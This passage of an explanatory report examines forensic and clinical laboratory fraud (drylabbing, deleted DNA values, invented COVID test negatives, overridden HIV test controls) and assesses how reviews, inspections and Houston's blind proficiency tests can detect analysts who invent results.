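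The small number of contradictions offers limited reassurance, because a guess is usually right when most of what the police submit as drugs really is drugs. Two of the seven misidentified samples were blue tablets with the markings of oxycodone, a strong opioid, at a time when chemists were seeing counterfeits that mainly contained tramadol, a weaker one. In both cases the instrument first detected tramadol and then oxycodone, and the laboratory certified oxycodone. The retests detected only tramadol. A chemist who grouped look-alike tablets and tested a few could easily have missed a counterfeit.

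Dookhan told investigators she might not be able to say which samples she had tested properly, and she had worked on an estimated 40,000 cases or more. At the FBI, investigators could open the instrument's files and identify every control that Blake had skipped. A colour test leaves only the chemist's note of what happened. In 2014, the Inspector General recommended that laboratories replace colour tests with an instrument that records its output, photograph the tests, or have a second chemist watch them.

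Without such records, the courts had to decide what to presume. The Supreme Judicial Court ruled in 2014 that if Dookhan had signed the certificate as either chemist, the defendant could treat her misconduct in the case as established. Defendants who had pleaded guilty still had to show a reasonable probability that they would not have done so had they known of the misconduct. The ruling went further than the Inspector General, who considered cases more suspect only if she was the primary chemist. In 2017, the court dismissed more than 21,000 drug convictions (Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General, *Summary of the Methodology for the Investigation of the Drug Laboratory*, 2021). Most of those defendants may well have had the drugs named on the certificates, but the state could no longer show which defendants did.

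### What Woods deleted

Woods often ran the tests whose results she misreported. After a scientist extracts DNA from a sample, an instrument measures how much there is, and the software automatically records a "quantification value". If there is enough DNA, the scientist copies it by PCR, as Blake did at the FBI, and then has to measure and interpret the resulting profile. If there is too little, work on that sample can stop.

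KOAA's *A legacy of doubt*, a Colorado television station's report on Woods's sentencing, describes what investigators set out in the affidavit for her arrest:

- She deleted quantification values, which a scientist can do only by hand.
- She lowered other values, so that a sample seemed to have no DNA or too little to copy.
- She deleted values from sexual assault samples and indicated that they contained no male DNA when they did.
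- She appeared to have run entire batches a second time without documenting it, and manipulated values that had been present in the first run.

Making a sample look empty let Woods skip copying the DNA and all the later steps. Prosecutors said she manipulated and omitted data to speed up her work, according to ABC News' *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data* (2026). She told investigators she did not really know why she did it.

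The Colorado Sun reports that CBI found no evidence that Woods had invented a DNA profile or a match, and her lawyer made a similar point in her defence. But a false report of "no male DNA" can end an investigation before anyone has a profile to compare with a suspect's. The district attorney, Alexis King, said that many of the cases never reached that stage. Such a report could also harm the accused, since the missing profile might have belonged to someone else.

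### Warnings in 2014 and 2018

In March 2014, a colleague noticed inconsistencies in Woods's data. A manager told her to correct them, and she did, without explaining why the data were missing. In 2018, CBI took her off criminal cases after another accusation of manipulating data, then reinstated her following a review. Nobody told the agency's director the results.

In September 2023, an intern reported an anomaly in Woods's test data, and CBI finally began a wider investigation. The agency put her on leave in October, and she retired the next month. The internal investigation initially found manipulated data in 654 cases from 2008 to 2023, and the total later passed 1,000.

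CBI's scientists reviewed one another's data, and officials told investigators that most of the discrepancies would not have been found without those reviews. One reviewer realised that Woods had deleted values to skip the copying step, and refused to sign off. Yet CBI also acknowledged that its existing review processes had not detected her tampering. Both statements can be true if reviewers noticed individual gaps and managers treated each one as an error to fix, as happened in the 2014 case. If the analyst can correct the file and resubmit it, the review improves the record of one sample, but nobody counts how often the same analyst's data go missing.

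Like Dookhan, Woods had a reputation for hard work that could innocently explain her high output. A colleague told investigators that she worked a lot of overtime, and that other scientists believed she cut corners to be a "top producer". Her lawyer called her CBI's hardest-working DNA scientist. At her sentencing, the defence estimated that she had handled an average of 338 cases a year, and about twice that in a few of those years, and argued that CBI explicitly required productivity. Without totals for Woods's colleagues or the number of samples in each case, these figures are much weaker evidence of an impossible output than Dookhan's.

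### The sentence and the outside reviews

Prosecutors charged Woods with 102 felonies in January 2025. In June 2026 she pleaded guilty to four: cybercrime, perjury, forgery and attempting to influence a public servant. On 8 September 2026, Judge Andrew Poland sentenced her to ten years in prison. He accepted that heavy workloads and poor supervision can exist, but said neither excuses a scientist from working honestly.

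A court threw out one murder conviction as a result of the investigation, although CBI has said that Woods's misconduct did not affect the DNA testing in that case. Reviewing her work also delayed cases she had never handled. The review made up half of CBI's laboratory work in 2024 and worsened an existing backlog. By 2025, more than 1,400 sexual assault cases were waiting for tests, and victims waited more than 500 days for results.

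CBI commissioned an outside review of its laboratories, which Forward Resolutions completed in July 2025, and Colorado's State Auditor carried out another. In a statement published by KOAA, CBI said the Forward Resolutions review had confirmed that its laboratories operate within national best practices. That is the agency's own summary of a review it ordered, and CBI said it was still working on many of the recommendations. A good result in 2025 doesn't explain why the tampering continued after the warnings of 2014 and 2018. CBI says the fraud was the work of one person and doesn't reflect its practices. This may be true of the tampering, but other people decided to return Woods to casework and failed to tell the director what the 2018 review had found.

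### Skipping a test and deleting its result

Dookhan was drylabbing when she reported a bench test she had not done. Woods's deletions were a form of falsification, because she hid a measurement that existed. She also skipped the copying step, but did not claim to have done it. Her false measurement made the step look unnecessary, so a reviewer who checked only that every required test had been done might have found nothing missing.

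The two kinds of misconduct also leave different evidence.

| What the analyst did | What an investigator might find | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a bench test without doing it | Too much reagent left, too few slides, too little time | Compare claimed tests with materials and working hours |
| Altered a vial after a bad result | Instrument runs that disagree, or evidence that tests negative | Open every run, or retest the original sample |
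| Deleted a DNA quantity | A blank where the software always records a number | List blank values by analyst |
| Lowered a DNA quantity | A believable number that differs from the original | Compare the worksheet with the instrument's file |
| Repeated a batch without documenting it | More instrument runs than the case file mentions | Count the runs |

A deleted value is the easiest of these to find if somebody looks across many cases. One blank may be a slip, and a reviewer who sees a single case file cannot tell whether it belongs to a pattern. A program could list every blank in the laboratory's records by analyst in a few minutes, without evaluating the chemistry, but it would miss the values that Woods had lowered. To catch those, the laboratory would have to keep the instrument's original output where the analyst could not edit it.

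## Clinical laboratories: patient results without a valid test behind them

Dookhan and Woods worked for laboratories that report to police and prosecutors. Clinical laboratories test samples from patients, who may use the results to decide whether to start treatment or stay away from other people. During the COVID-19 pandemic, LabElite, a testing company in Chicago, told patients they did not have the virus without having tested their swabs. In 2002 and 2003, staff at Maryland General Hospital in Baltimore ran tests for HIV and hepatitis but reported results even when the checks on the instrument had failed.

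### What LabElite did with its swabs

Zishan Alvi co-owned and ran LabElite, which began offering rapid and PCR tests in late 2020. For a PCR test, a worker swabs the patient's nose and seals the swab in a tube. The laboratory extracts the genetic material, converts any viral RNA into DNA, and copies it by PCR, the process Blake used on crime-scene evidence. The primers fit only the virus, so the signal should grow only if the virus is present. Many PCR tests also look for a human gene. Finding it shows that the swab picked up cells and that the chemicals worked. If neither the virus nor the human gene appears, the laboratory cannot call the result negative.

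LabElite began inventing results in March 2021, according to the summary of Alvi's plea agreement in *Illinois man pleads guilty in $14 million COVID-19 testing fraud scheme* (Schencker, 2024). Patients were complaining about delays, and the company told them they were negative before it had processed their tests. When the omicron variant spread that winter, more swabs arrived than the laboratory could test, and at times they piled up in garbage bags. On Alvi's instructions, employees threw away swabs that were weeks old and reported them as negative.

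Alvi also saved money by having staff use less of the test chemicals. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chicago Lab Owner Sentenced to Seven Years in Prison* calls this diluting the tests. The dilution made some results inconclusive, and LabElite reported those as negative too.

| What happened to the swab | What LabElite told the patient | Type of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| It was still waiting for a test | Negative | Drylabbing |
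| Staff threw it away untested | Negative | Drylabbing |
| Staff ran a diluted test, which was inconclusive | Negative | Falsification |
| Staff tested it late and found the virus, after reporting a negative | Nothing further | Withholding a real result |

The last row comes from the 2023 indictment, as Block Club Chicago (2023) reported it. The late tests could have limited the harm, because they identified some of the people who most needed a correction. But a correction would have revealed that the earlier result was false.

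A negative was the safest result to invent because patients who test negative usually have no reason to ask for another test, and because an invented negative is often right by chance. If a tenth of the discarded swabs carried the virus, 900 of every 1,000 invented negatives would have been correct, and the other 100 patients might have gone out and infected others.

The federal government, which was paying laboratories to test people without health insurance, paid LabElite more than $14 million for fraudulent claims. CBS News' *COVID-19 testing lab owner pleads guilty to $14 million fraud scheme* says Alvi admitted billing for more than 85,000 tests that the company never processed. Some of these may have been diluted tests rather than unprocessed ones, because a second U.S. Department of Justice release says the fraudulent claims included tests done incorrectly.

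### How the false results came to light

Some patients tested positive for the virus elsewhere while they were waiting for LabElite's results. One customer tested positive on a rapid test at a LabElite event and again at home, but LabElite later sent her a negative PCR result from the same event.

Such a conflict is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the laboratory skipped the test. The customer told Block Club Chicago that the worker had put the swab in her nose and immediately removed it, so the swab may have collected too little virus for even a properly run test to detect. Two tests taken a few days apart can also give different results that are both correct.

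In January 2022, inspectors from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories, visited a LabElite site in Dubuque, Iowa. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FBI raids another Illinois COVID-19 lab*, they found that the site had not reported thousands of test results, had mishandled rapid tests and had no qualified director. CMS issued its most serious type of citation. The findings covered poor practice at this one site and did not include the invented negatives in Chicago. The FBI searched the company's headquarters on 23 February.

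Neither of the Justice Department's releases explains how investigators established that LabElite had not run particular tests. Alvi pleaded guilty in September 2024, so prosecutors never had to present that evidence at trial. In June 2025, Judge John J. Tharp Jr. sentenced Alvi to seven years in prison and ordered him to repay $14.2 million.

Massachusetts retested many of the Hinton laboratory's drug samples, but investigators could not have retested the swabs that staff had thrown away. They would have needed other evidence of testing. A PCR machine normally saves a file for each run, so a negative result that matches no run is unsupported. The amount of test chemicals a laboratory bought also limits how many tests it can have done, although that limit is less reliable if staff diluted the chemicals.

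Health officials could also have looked for a suspiciously low share of positives. If a quarter of the people tested in a city have the virus and one laboratory invents half of its results, all as negatives, only about an eighth of its results will be positive. Dookhan would have passed this check because she reported the usual proportion of negatives. The check works only if laboratories report all their results to the authorities, which LabElite's Iowa site had failed to do.

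### Other companies accused of inventing negatives

Center for COVID Control, another Illinois company, sent swabs from testing sites around the country to Doctors Clinical Laboratory. Former employees said that managers had told them to lie to customers by calling untested samples negative or inconclusive (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison files lawsuit against COVID-19 testing sites, lab*, 2022). Some people in Minnesota also reported getting results without ever giving a sample. If they were right, those results had no test behind them, and establishing that doesn't require examining a PCR file.

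CMS inspectors had compared the number of swabs the laboratory took in with the number it tested on time. NBC Chicago reports that the laboratory collected more than 84,000 swabs in 11 days in November and failed to test nearly half of them within the required period. Late testing doesn't show that the laboratory invented results, but a backlog that large is a reason to check whether any patients received a result before their swabs were tested.

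In Los Angeles, Sameday Technologies settled allegations that it had told more than 500 clients they were negative without running their tests, according to Fortune (2022).

In the largest alleged scheme, prosecutors in Chicago filed an indictment on 19 October 2026 against Rajesh Patel, an executive at a laboratory in Hillside, Illinois. Patel allegedly created about 380,000 negative results in the laboratory's information system, the database from which it released results (Hecke, 2026, *Suburban lab executive faked 380,000 COVID tests in $66 million fraud*). The government allegedly paid $44.1 million in claims. Prosecutors have yet to prove the charges.

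The indictment also alleges that many of the supposed patients did not exist or had never given a sample. LabElite's victims could complain about a delay or get a second test, but nobody would have been waiting for these patients' results. If the allegations are true, this could help explain why more than five years passed between the first fake results, in May 2021, and the indictment. An auditor could still have checked whether each result in the database came from an instrument or was entered by hand.

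### Maryland General Hospital: failed controls and reported results

Maryland General's laboratory tested blood for HIV and hepatitis on an automated instrument and ran control samples alongside patients' samples. If a control reading falls outside the acceptable range, staff should withhold the patients' results until they have fixed the problem and repeated the tests.

State health officials found in January 2004 that staff had overridden these controls, according to The Advocate (2004). Westgard's *Maryland General*, from a website on laboratory quality control, says analysts had apparently altered the control values to bring them within the range. The controls had run and given bad readings, so this was falsification, like the peak shaving the California committee described.

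According to a member of Congress's account of the investigations in the Congressional Record (2004), the hospital issued more than 450 questionable results between June 2002 and August 2003. In the same period, the College of American Pathologists, a professional body, inspected the laboratory and accredited it for two years. The certificate bore the College's standard wording for accredited laboratories, "Accredited with Distinction".

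A laboratory worker named Williams and several colleagues had complained anonymously, but the state did not find the problems. Kristin Turner, a former technician, later wrote to Baltimore's health officials. Blood had splashed on her while she was using the instrument, and she later contracted HIV and hepatitis. City officials forwarded her letter to the state regulators, who inspected the laboratory in January.

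The altered values may help explain why earlier reviewers saw nothing wrong. An acceptable control value looks the same on paper whether it came from the instrument or an analyst. To detect the change, a reviewer would have had to compare the value with the instrument's original reading. At LabElite, by contrast, no original reading existed for swabs that staff had thrown away.

A failed control doesn't show whether a patient's result was wrong, or in which direction. Maryland's health secretary, Nelson Sabatini, said the hospital might have told some people with HIV that they were negative and some without it that they were positive. The hospital had not warned these patients. It first estimated that about 460 people were affected, but a state report in April 2004 said thousands of results might be incorrect (The Advocate, *Maryland hospital's HIV, hepatitis C testing problems worse than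 previously reported*, 2004).

The hospital began retesting patients, but at the end of March it was still looking for 180 of them. Retesting a patient is also different from retesting the original blood, because if an HIV test was negative in 2002 and positive in 2004, the hospital may have missed an infection, or the patient may have caught the virus in between.

At a House subcommittee hearing in May, witnesses blamed persistent equipment problems, ignored complaints and poor communication between the bodies that inspected the laboratory, according to The Advocate's *Maryland hospital faces congressional review over HIV test scandal* (2004). One inspector may dismiss a complaint as an isolated grievance if another has heard the same complaint and not passed it on.

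The hospital's correction plan included monthly progress reports to the state and a full-time employee for quality assurance, according to The Washington Times (2004). The hospital also stopped taking new contracts to test for other facilities. The reports gave the state information more often than periodic inspections could, but the hospital wrote them itself. By September, the laboratory again complied with federal Medicare rules.

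### What the federal rules can detect

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) of 1988 set quality standards for American laboratories that test patients. In testimony on Maryland General, CMS said the law arose from hearings about women who had died after laboratories misread their Pap smears, and from the spread of small testing machines beyond traditional laboratories.

A Pap smear is a slide of cells from the cervix. The person reading it looks through a microscope for abnormal cells, and there may be only a few among thousands of normal ones. Most smears are normal, so someone who barely glances at the slide and writes "normal" will usually be right. The microscope doesn't record what the person looked at or for how long, so there may be no raw data to check the report against.

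CLIA limits how many slides one person may read in a day. Someone who reports 400 slides in eight hours had an average of 72 seconds for each, including time to change slides and record results. An inspector can work this out without examining the slides. The limit covers a person's work at all laboratories combined, because someone with two jobs could otherwise read the maximum at both.

A workload limit can expose a reader who skips so many slides that their reported total is implausible, but it cannot show which slides they skipped. It also cannot catch a reader who skips slides while staying below the limit. A similar limit would have flagged Dookhan, but CLIA does not cover crime laboratories.

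The limit also covers only people who read slides, but an inspector could make a similar calculation for machines. If a PCR machine tests 94 swabs every two hours, it can test at most 1,128 a day. Doctors Clinical Laboratory took in more than 7,600 swabs a day during its 11-day surge, so it would have needed seven such machines running nonstop. If a laboratory with only three reports results for every swab on time, either another laboratory is helping or some of the results are false.

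**Proficiency tests.** CLIA also requires regular open proficiency tests, in which the laboratory knows which samples are tests. These can identify a laboratory that gives wrong answers, but would probably not detect one that skips tests only on patients. LabElite could have tested a few proficiency samples correctly while thousands of swabs sat in bags. Maryland General's staff could have repeated a proficiency sample until the controls passed. The tests might still have exposed the hospital if its instrument was too faulty to produce the right answers however carefully staff used it.

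A laboratory may not send its proficiency test samples to another laboratory for analysis. Otherwise, a laboratory with broken equipment could forward the samples, copy the answers and pass. If laboratories obey the ban, proficiency testing can reveal that a laboratory is unable to run a test, but not that it chose not to run a test it could have run on a patient's sample. The ban is hard to enforce from the answers alone, since two laboratories that both do the work properly should agree.

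CLIA certificates name the laboratory's owner and its medical director, and a specialist quoted in CAP Today says they are directly responsible for everything that happens there. Senior managers at Maryland General lost their jobs partly because they had not followed through on their duties. At LabElite, the owner ordered the fraud and lied to the laboratory's directors about it, and the indictment says he told staff to hide the diluted tests from them. A director cannot prevent such fraud by relying on what the owner and staff say, but might notice it by opening the instrument's files.

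**Inspections.** Inspectors are the most likely to discover that a test never took place, but only if they choose results the laboratory has already reported and ask for the instrument's record of each. Checking 30 randomly chosen negative results this way gives a 96% chance of finding at least one that was reported without a test if 10% of the laboratory's negatives were, and a 26% chance if 1% were.

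An inspector who starts from reported results can find swabs that staff threw away, because the patient has a result but the machine has no record of a run. But the inspector can miss positives that the laboratory found late and withheld, if they confirm that a run exists without reading its result. To find those directly, the inspector has to start from the machine's positive results and check what the laboratory told each patient.

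Inspections also have to happen while the laboratory is still open. The College's accreditation of Maryland General lasted two years, but LabElite operated for only about 15 months. Complaints can bring inspectors in sooner, as Turner's did, if someone follows up on them.

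## Houston's crime laboratory: invented drug results and blind proficiency tests

The federal rules for clinical laboratories rely on open proficiency tests, in which analysts know they are being tested. Since 2015, Houston's crime laboratory has also used blind tests, which disguise test samples as ordinary evidence. Its predecessor, which the city's police ran, had employed two chemists who invented drug results. The blind tests have measured errors, but there is little evidence so far that they can catch someone who invents results.

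### Four invented results

Houston police closed the DNA section of their laboratory in late 2002 after an outside audit. The city later hired Michael Bromwich, a former Justice Department official, to investigate the whole laboratory. His inquiry took two years and cost $5.3 million, according to the Innocence Project's *Houston lab probe leads to more questions*. He found severe problems in DNA testing and blood typing. In May 2005 he also reported four cases of drylabbing in the controlled substances section, which tested suspected drugs. That section did about 75% of the police department's forensic work, according to the Death Penalty Information Center.

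Bromwich's report did not name the two analysts, but the Houston Police Department's *HPD Response to Second Report by Independent Investigator* (2005) named them the next day as James Price and Vipul Patel. Reason's *'Drylabbing' in Houston*, which quotes the Houston Chronicle, describes the four cases.

| Year | Analyst | What the analyst did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Price | Faked a test that identified a tablet as a "date rape" drug | The defendant faced reduced charges |
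| 1999 | Patel | Identified tablets as a controlled substance without testing them, and falsified data to support this incorrect result | Written reprimand |
| 1999 | Patel | Tested one of two tablets and used its data for both | Three-day suspension |
| 2000 | Price | Put a printout of a colleague's results from another case in his own file | He resigned after the police chief considered dismissing him |

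In the last two cases, the file contained genuine data from the wrong sample, like the renamed files that the California committee warned about. To catch this, an auditor would have had to check which tablet or case each printout came from.

Supervisors caught all four cases before anyone could use the results in court (Whited, 2005, *Report details more problems with HPD crime lab*). They used technical reviews, in which a second qualified person checks the analyst's notes and data. In the equivalent reviews at the FBI, reviewers missed Jacqueline Blake's empty controls because they did not see the raw data.

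There may have been more than four cases. Bromwich (2006) says in *Fifth Report of the Independent Investigator* that supervisors often "merely went through the motions" of a technical review, sometimes after the laboratory had already issued the result. Many of Price's cases had no technical review. In another analyst's file, someone had changed the result of 43 colour tests from negative to positive without leaving initials, a date or a reason. The investigators could not tell whether the analyst had misread the tests or somebody had repeated them.

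Easton reports in *Houston Police Lab Review Finds Lax Supervision, Possible Misconduct* that Bromwich said the supervisors had taken "swift and appropriate action" over the four cases. The police department reviewed all 574 of Price's cases in June 2000, but it did not review Patel's, and in 2005 it could not explain why. Patel was still testing evidence when Bromwich's findings appeared. The department then took him off analysis as a precaution, saying it had no reason to believe he had done anything wrong since his punishment.

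Bromwich's team later reviewed 366 of Patel's cases and found major problems in 18. The team's findings included another potential drylabbing incident, which an earlier review might have found while the evidence and memories were fresher.

### Tablets identified by eye

The two analysts' files had major problems less often than their colleagues' files. Bromwich found them in 5% of Patel's cases and 3% of Price's, compared with 116 of 513 cases (23%) in a general sample of the section's work. The comparison is unfair to the colleagues, because the investigators had weighted the general sample towards difficult analyses. But most of the problems in that sample came from practices that the laboratory allowed.

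In 72 of these cases, an analyst identified a tablet by comparing its colour, shape and markings with a reference book, and the report did not reveal that nobody had tested it chemically. Analysts also commonly assumed that codeine cough syrup contained no more than 200 milligrams of codeine per 100 millilitres, then reported the quantity as if they had measured it.

Bromwich did not call this drylabbing. The analysts were following the laboratory's custom, and they had at least looked at the tablets. But a lawyer reading one of these reports would have believed that the analyst had run a chemical test when none had been done. Some reports avoided this by stating that the analyst had identified the tablet by appearance alone. Tablets are easy to counterfeit, as the Massachusetts laboratory's false oxycodone showed. From April 2004, the Houston laboratory told analysts to do a full analysis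 before reporting a tablet.

The section gained accreditation in May 2005, the same month that Bromwich reported the four invented results.

### How to make a false case

On 3 April 2014, the city transferred most of the police laboratory's work to the Houston Forensic Science Center, a public corporation with its own board (Texas Forensic Science Commission, 2014). The following year, the center announced that it had put its first blind samples into the toxicology section, which tests blood and urine for alcohol and drugs (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015).

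Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, explain how the programme works. The Center's Quality Division, which is separate from the testing sections, makes the cases. For a false drunk-driving case:

1. The staff buy tubes of blood with a known alcohol concentration from an outside company, remove the labels and put the tubes in the kind of kit the police use.
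2. They fill in the form with an invented driver's name, date of birth and licence number, and a real street address.
3. They reserve a genuine police case number that fits the date of the supposed offence, and submit the case under the name of an officer who has agreed to this.
4. They have the kit delivered to the police property room, where it gets a barcode like any other evidence.
5. Case managers, who handle contact between the police and the laboratory, collect the kit and bring the tubes to an analyst.
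6. When the analyst reports a concentration, the Quality Division compares it with the known one, allowing for measurement uncertainty.

Other types of evidence take more work. For drug cases, the staff use purchased drugs mixed with other powders, harmless substances, or drugs the police were about to destroy. For fingerprints, volunteers handle cans or tools, and the county sheriff lets the Center enter their prints into a local database under false names. For DNA, the staff put saliva or blood on objects such as knives. The test has to stop before anyone searches the national DNA database, because the Center may not enter false profiles there.

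An article in the Houston Law Review, *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, gives further examples from interviews with the Center's managers. Bullets fired into a water tank look too clean, so the firearms manager has also fired into other materials, including a cow's liver. To make a new phone look used, the staff ask people they know to call and message it for a while.

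Analysts know that the programme exists but not which cases are false, though some of their managers do. Case managers learn the numbers of the false blood cases so that they can put only one in each rack. The fingerprint supervisor gets a list so that no examiner sees the same volunteer's prints twice, and the firearms manager helps make the evidence. These arrangements help keep the tests secret from analysts, but a supervisor could warn an analyst they wanted to protect. This is a realistic concern, because Dookhan's supervisors relied on her for help with their own work.

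### How many cases, and how many analysts recognise

The Center submitted 973 blind cases from 2015 to 2018, according to Hundl and colleagues. Analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests, about one for every 18 completed.

Analysts recognised some blind test cases from small details. Toxicologists noticed that the Quality Division's handwriting was neater than most police officers', so the division's staff began filling in forms with their non-dominant hands. One fingerprint analyst objected that "no one holds a crowbar like this". A firearms examiner recognised a gun that had been through the laboratory before because it "smelled familiar". Early in the programme, someone put several false blood cases with nearly consecutive numbers in one rack.

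The Center learns about these mistakes from the analysts. Its director, Peter Stout, gives a $10 coffee card to anyone who correctly identifies a false case and collects a dollar from anyone who guesses wrong. Analysts reportedly enjoy the game, but one who invents results has a good reason to recognise a false case silently, test it properly and go back to inventing the others. A drylabber may therefore spot false cases more easily than the 51 recognitions suggest.

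The Center still submits cases at about the same pace. The Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) gives these figures for March and April 2026:

| Section | Monthly goal for submissions | Completed in March | Completed in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 12 | 21 | 15 |
| Seized drugs | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Forensic biology | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Firearms | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fingerprint processing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
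| Multimedia | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 37 | 34 |

The table leaves out "blind verification", in which a second examiner repeats a comparison without seeing the first examiner's conclusion. The Center met its submission goal in both months. It completed more cases than it submitted, presumably because it had submitted some of them earlier.

Twenty-five blind cases a month is 300 a year, or about 1% of the more than 30,000 requests the Center handles annually. That total may include work outside the programme, so the share could be higher. The original aim was for blind cases to make up 5% of each section's work. Coverage is also uneven within sections. Of the 36 blind toxicology cases completed in the two months, 35 tested for alcohol and one for drugs.

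### What the programme has found, and what it costs

The Center judged all 901 completed cases from 2015 to 2018 satisfactory. The true error rate could still be above zero after a perfect score, especially if the sample is small. If analysts make no errors in *n* cases, the highest error rate consistent with this at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* reports no errors in 381 toxicology cases, 141 fingerprint cases and 25 firearms cases, for which the formula gives upper limits of 0.8%, 2.1% and 11% respectively.

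Fingerprints do not always survive on an object, so the Center also rated a report of no prints "satisfactory" if the analyst had used the right techniques in the right order. An analyst who wrote down those techniques without using them might pass, unless somebody examined the object for traces of powder or chemicals.

The programme has exposed problems that had nothing to do with analysts. A tube of blood broke on its way to another laboratory, which led managers to look for better packaging. A refrigerator holding 529 samples, 16 of them blind, failed for almost four hours. The alcohol concentrations in the blind samples had not changed, so the Center could conclude that the real evidence was probably unharmed too.

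The Center set up the programme without a substantial budget increase, but it already had a Quality Division whose staff could do the work. Many small laboratories have no such division. Telephones and computers for false cases are expensive, so the Center's staff look for cheap ones in pawnshops. False cases also use analysts' time, which is less visible, because each takes as long as a real one. At the 5% target, analysts would work on one false case for every 19 real ones. Laboratories could spend less on making samples by exchanging them, but this would not reduce the work of testing them.

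### Blind and open tests compared

Laboratories do worse when they do not know they are being tested. In a 1977 national study, researchers sent laboratories open samples and blind ones that resembled routine submissions. The laboratories missed positives and reported false positives more often on the blind samples, according to Hundl and colleagues.

*Solving Daubert's Dilemma* recounts how the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the American public health agency, compared clinical laboratories' scores on open and blind tests. Most of the laboratories had perfect scores on open tests, when they knew they were being tested. The same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower on blind tests, when they didn't know, and the CDC rated those scores as unacceptable.

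The laboratories had given the open samples to their most experienced staff, tested them repeatedly or sent them to another laboratory. Scores on open tests are therefore a poor estimate of the error rate in daily work. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that open tests may also be easier than real cases.

None of this shows that the laboratories invented their routine results, since an overworked technician using a badly calibrated instrument could produce the same gap. But the laboratories took special care over open tests, which is another reason not to treat a perfect score on one as evidence against drylabbing.

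Blind testing can also make analysts more careful with every sample. Hundl and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that blind testing could reduce error rates by as much as 46%, depending on the analysts' bias and the penalties they face. Drylabbers may be harder to deter because they are already risking their careers.

### Whether a blind test has caught a drylabber

*Solving Daubert's Dilemma* argues that a programme as large as Houston's would do much to deter or expose chemists like Dookhan. This is still a prediction, since Houston's published results include no drylabber, and technical reviews, not blind tests, caught Price and Patel. Military drug-testing laboratories have used blind samples since the 1980s but have not published their data in scientific journals.

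Dateline's test of Atlas Bioscience with contaminated supplements came closest to success. But journalists arranged it only once, outside any quality programme, and it could not show whether anyone had run the samples through an instrument.

Houston's perfect record could mean that nobody there invents results, perhaps because the programme deters it. It could also mean that someone does and usually guesses right. The harder the answers are to guess, the less likely this second explanation is.

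### Why guesses are often right

As in Massachusetts, an analyst's guess is usually right because most of what the police submit as drugs is drugs. The analyst also sees the evidence and often the officer's notes, which make guessing easier. In one of the Houston cases, the analyst had done no tests and confirmed what the officer suspected.

Let *f* be the share of results that an analyst invents, and *g* the probability that an invented result is right. A blind sample exposes the analyst only if they invent the result and guess wrong, which has probability *f*(1 − *g*). The chance that at least one of *n* blind samples exposes them is therefore

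1 − (1 − *f*(1 − *g*))^*n*

The table shows the result for an analyst who invents a tenth of their results.

| Chance that a guess is right | Exposed by 20 samples | Exposed by 60 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | Over 99% | 29 |
| 50% | 64% | 95% | 59 |
| 90% | 18% | 45% | 299 |
| 99% | 2% | 6% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the analyst never recognises a blind sample, and that the samples are independent of one another.

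Houston's blood-alcohol tests do well by this measure because the analyst has to report a number. Eight toxicologists completed 317 of them by July 2018, an average of about 40 each. The blood contained no alcohol in 89 tests and one of five concentrations in the other 228, so even someone who could tell which samples contained alcohol would rarely have guessed the amount. If a guess was right 10% of the time, 40 samples would have had a 98% chance of exposing a toxicologist who invented a tenth of their results.

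Invented results are harder to catch in the drug section. Its goal of seven blind cases a month comes to 84 a year, or about eight per analyst if ten analysts shared them equally. If an analyst invented a tenth of their results and guessed right 90% of the time, eight blind cases would have only an 8% chance of exposing an error. If the analyst invented half of their results, the chance would still be only 34%.

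By the same reasoning, a low error rate doesn't prove that analysts ran every test. If an analyst makes errors only by guessing wrong, the error rate is *f*(1 − *g*). If guesses are right 95% of the time, analysts in a section with a 1% error rate could be inventing a fifth of its results.

### Samples that a guesser gets wrong

A laboratory can improve its chances of exposing a guesser by submitting more blind samples, but it needs far fewer if it chooses samples for which the obvious answer is often wrong. Suppose a guesser always gives the obvious answer. If that answer is wrong for half of the blind samples instead of a tenth, the chance of exposure with 60 samples rises from 45% to 95%. Without changing the kind of samples it submits, the laboratory would need about 300 to reach 95%.

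The result an analyst would guess depends on what the laboratory tests. A drug chemist who guesses will usually report a drug, so blind tests need to include harmless powders in envelopes marked as cocaine, and counterfeit tablets with the markings of a real medicine. Hundl and colleagues say that Houston's blind drug cases include substances that are not controlled, but that the drugs it submits are common in the area, which are also the easiest to guess. A bag with two tablets that look alike but contain different drugs would catch an analyst who copied one tablet's data to the other, as Patel did. At LabElite the easiest guess was negative, so a blind test there would have needed swabs that carried the virus.

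In an early study, *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988) sent 50 commercial laboratories urine containing commonly abused drugs and urine containing none, some openly and some blind. A laboratory that reported every sample as clean, or every sample as positive, would have failed.

Unusual samples are easier to recognise as tests, which limits how many a laboratory can use. In a Dutch police laboratory, firearms examiners identified three of 21 blind cases as tests because each combined cartridge cases from more than one gun, which real requests seldom did. Drug samples with unexpected contents should be harder to spot, because such samples also occur in real cases. Grits for Breakfast (2016), a blog on Texas criminal justice, describes how the Houston laboratory kept testing drug evidence after defendants had pleaded guilty, and for years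 sent prosecutors reports that some of it contained no controlled substance. An analyst who guessed the expected drug instead of testing those samples would have appeared to confirm the convictions.

The laboratory should also report results for the unexpected samples separately. If those samples are harder to analyze than ordinary evidence, a single average that includes them will make honest analysts look less accurate than they are in daily work.

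A wrong answer on a blind sample does not prove that the analyst invented it, so someone has to check the instrument's files to find out whether the test took place. The Center told its analysts that it would treat errors in blind tests like any other quality problem, which probably helped to win their support. But if managers only correct the result and retrain the analyst, a drylabber can keep inventing results, as Woods did after her manager told her to correct her data.

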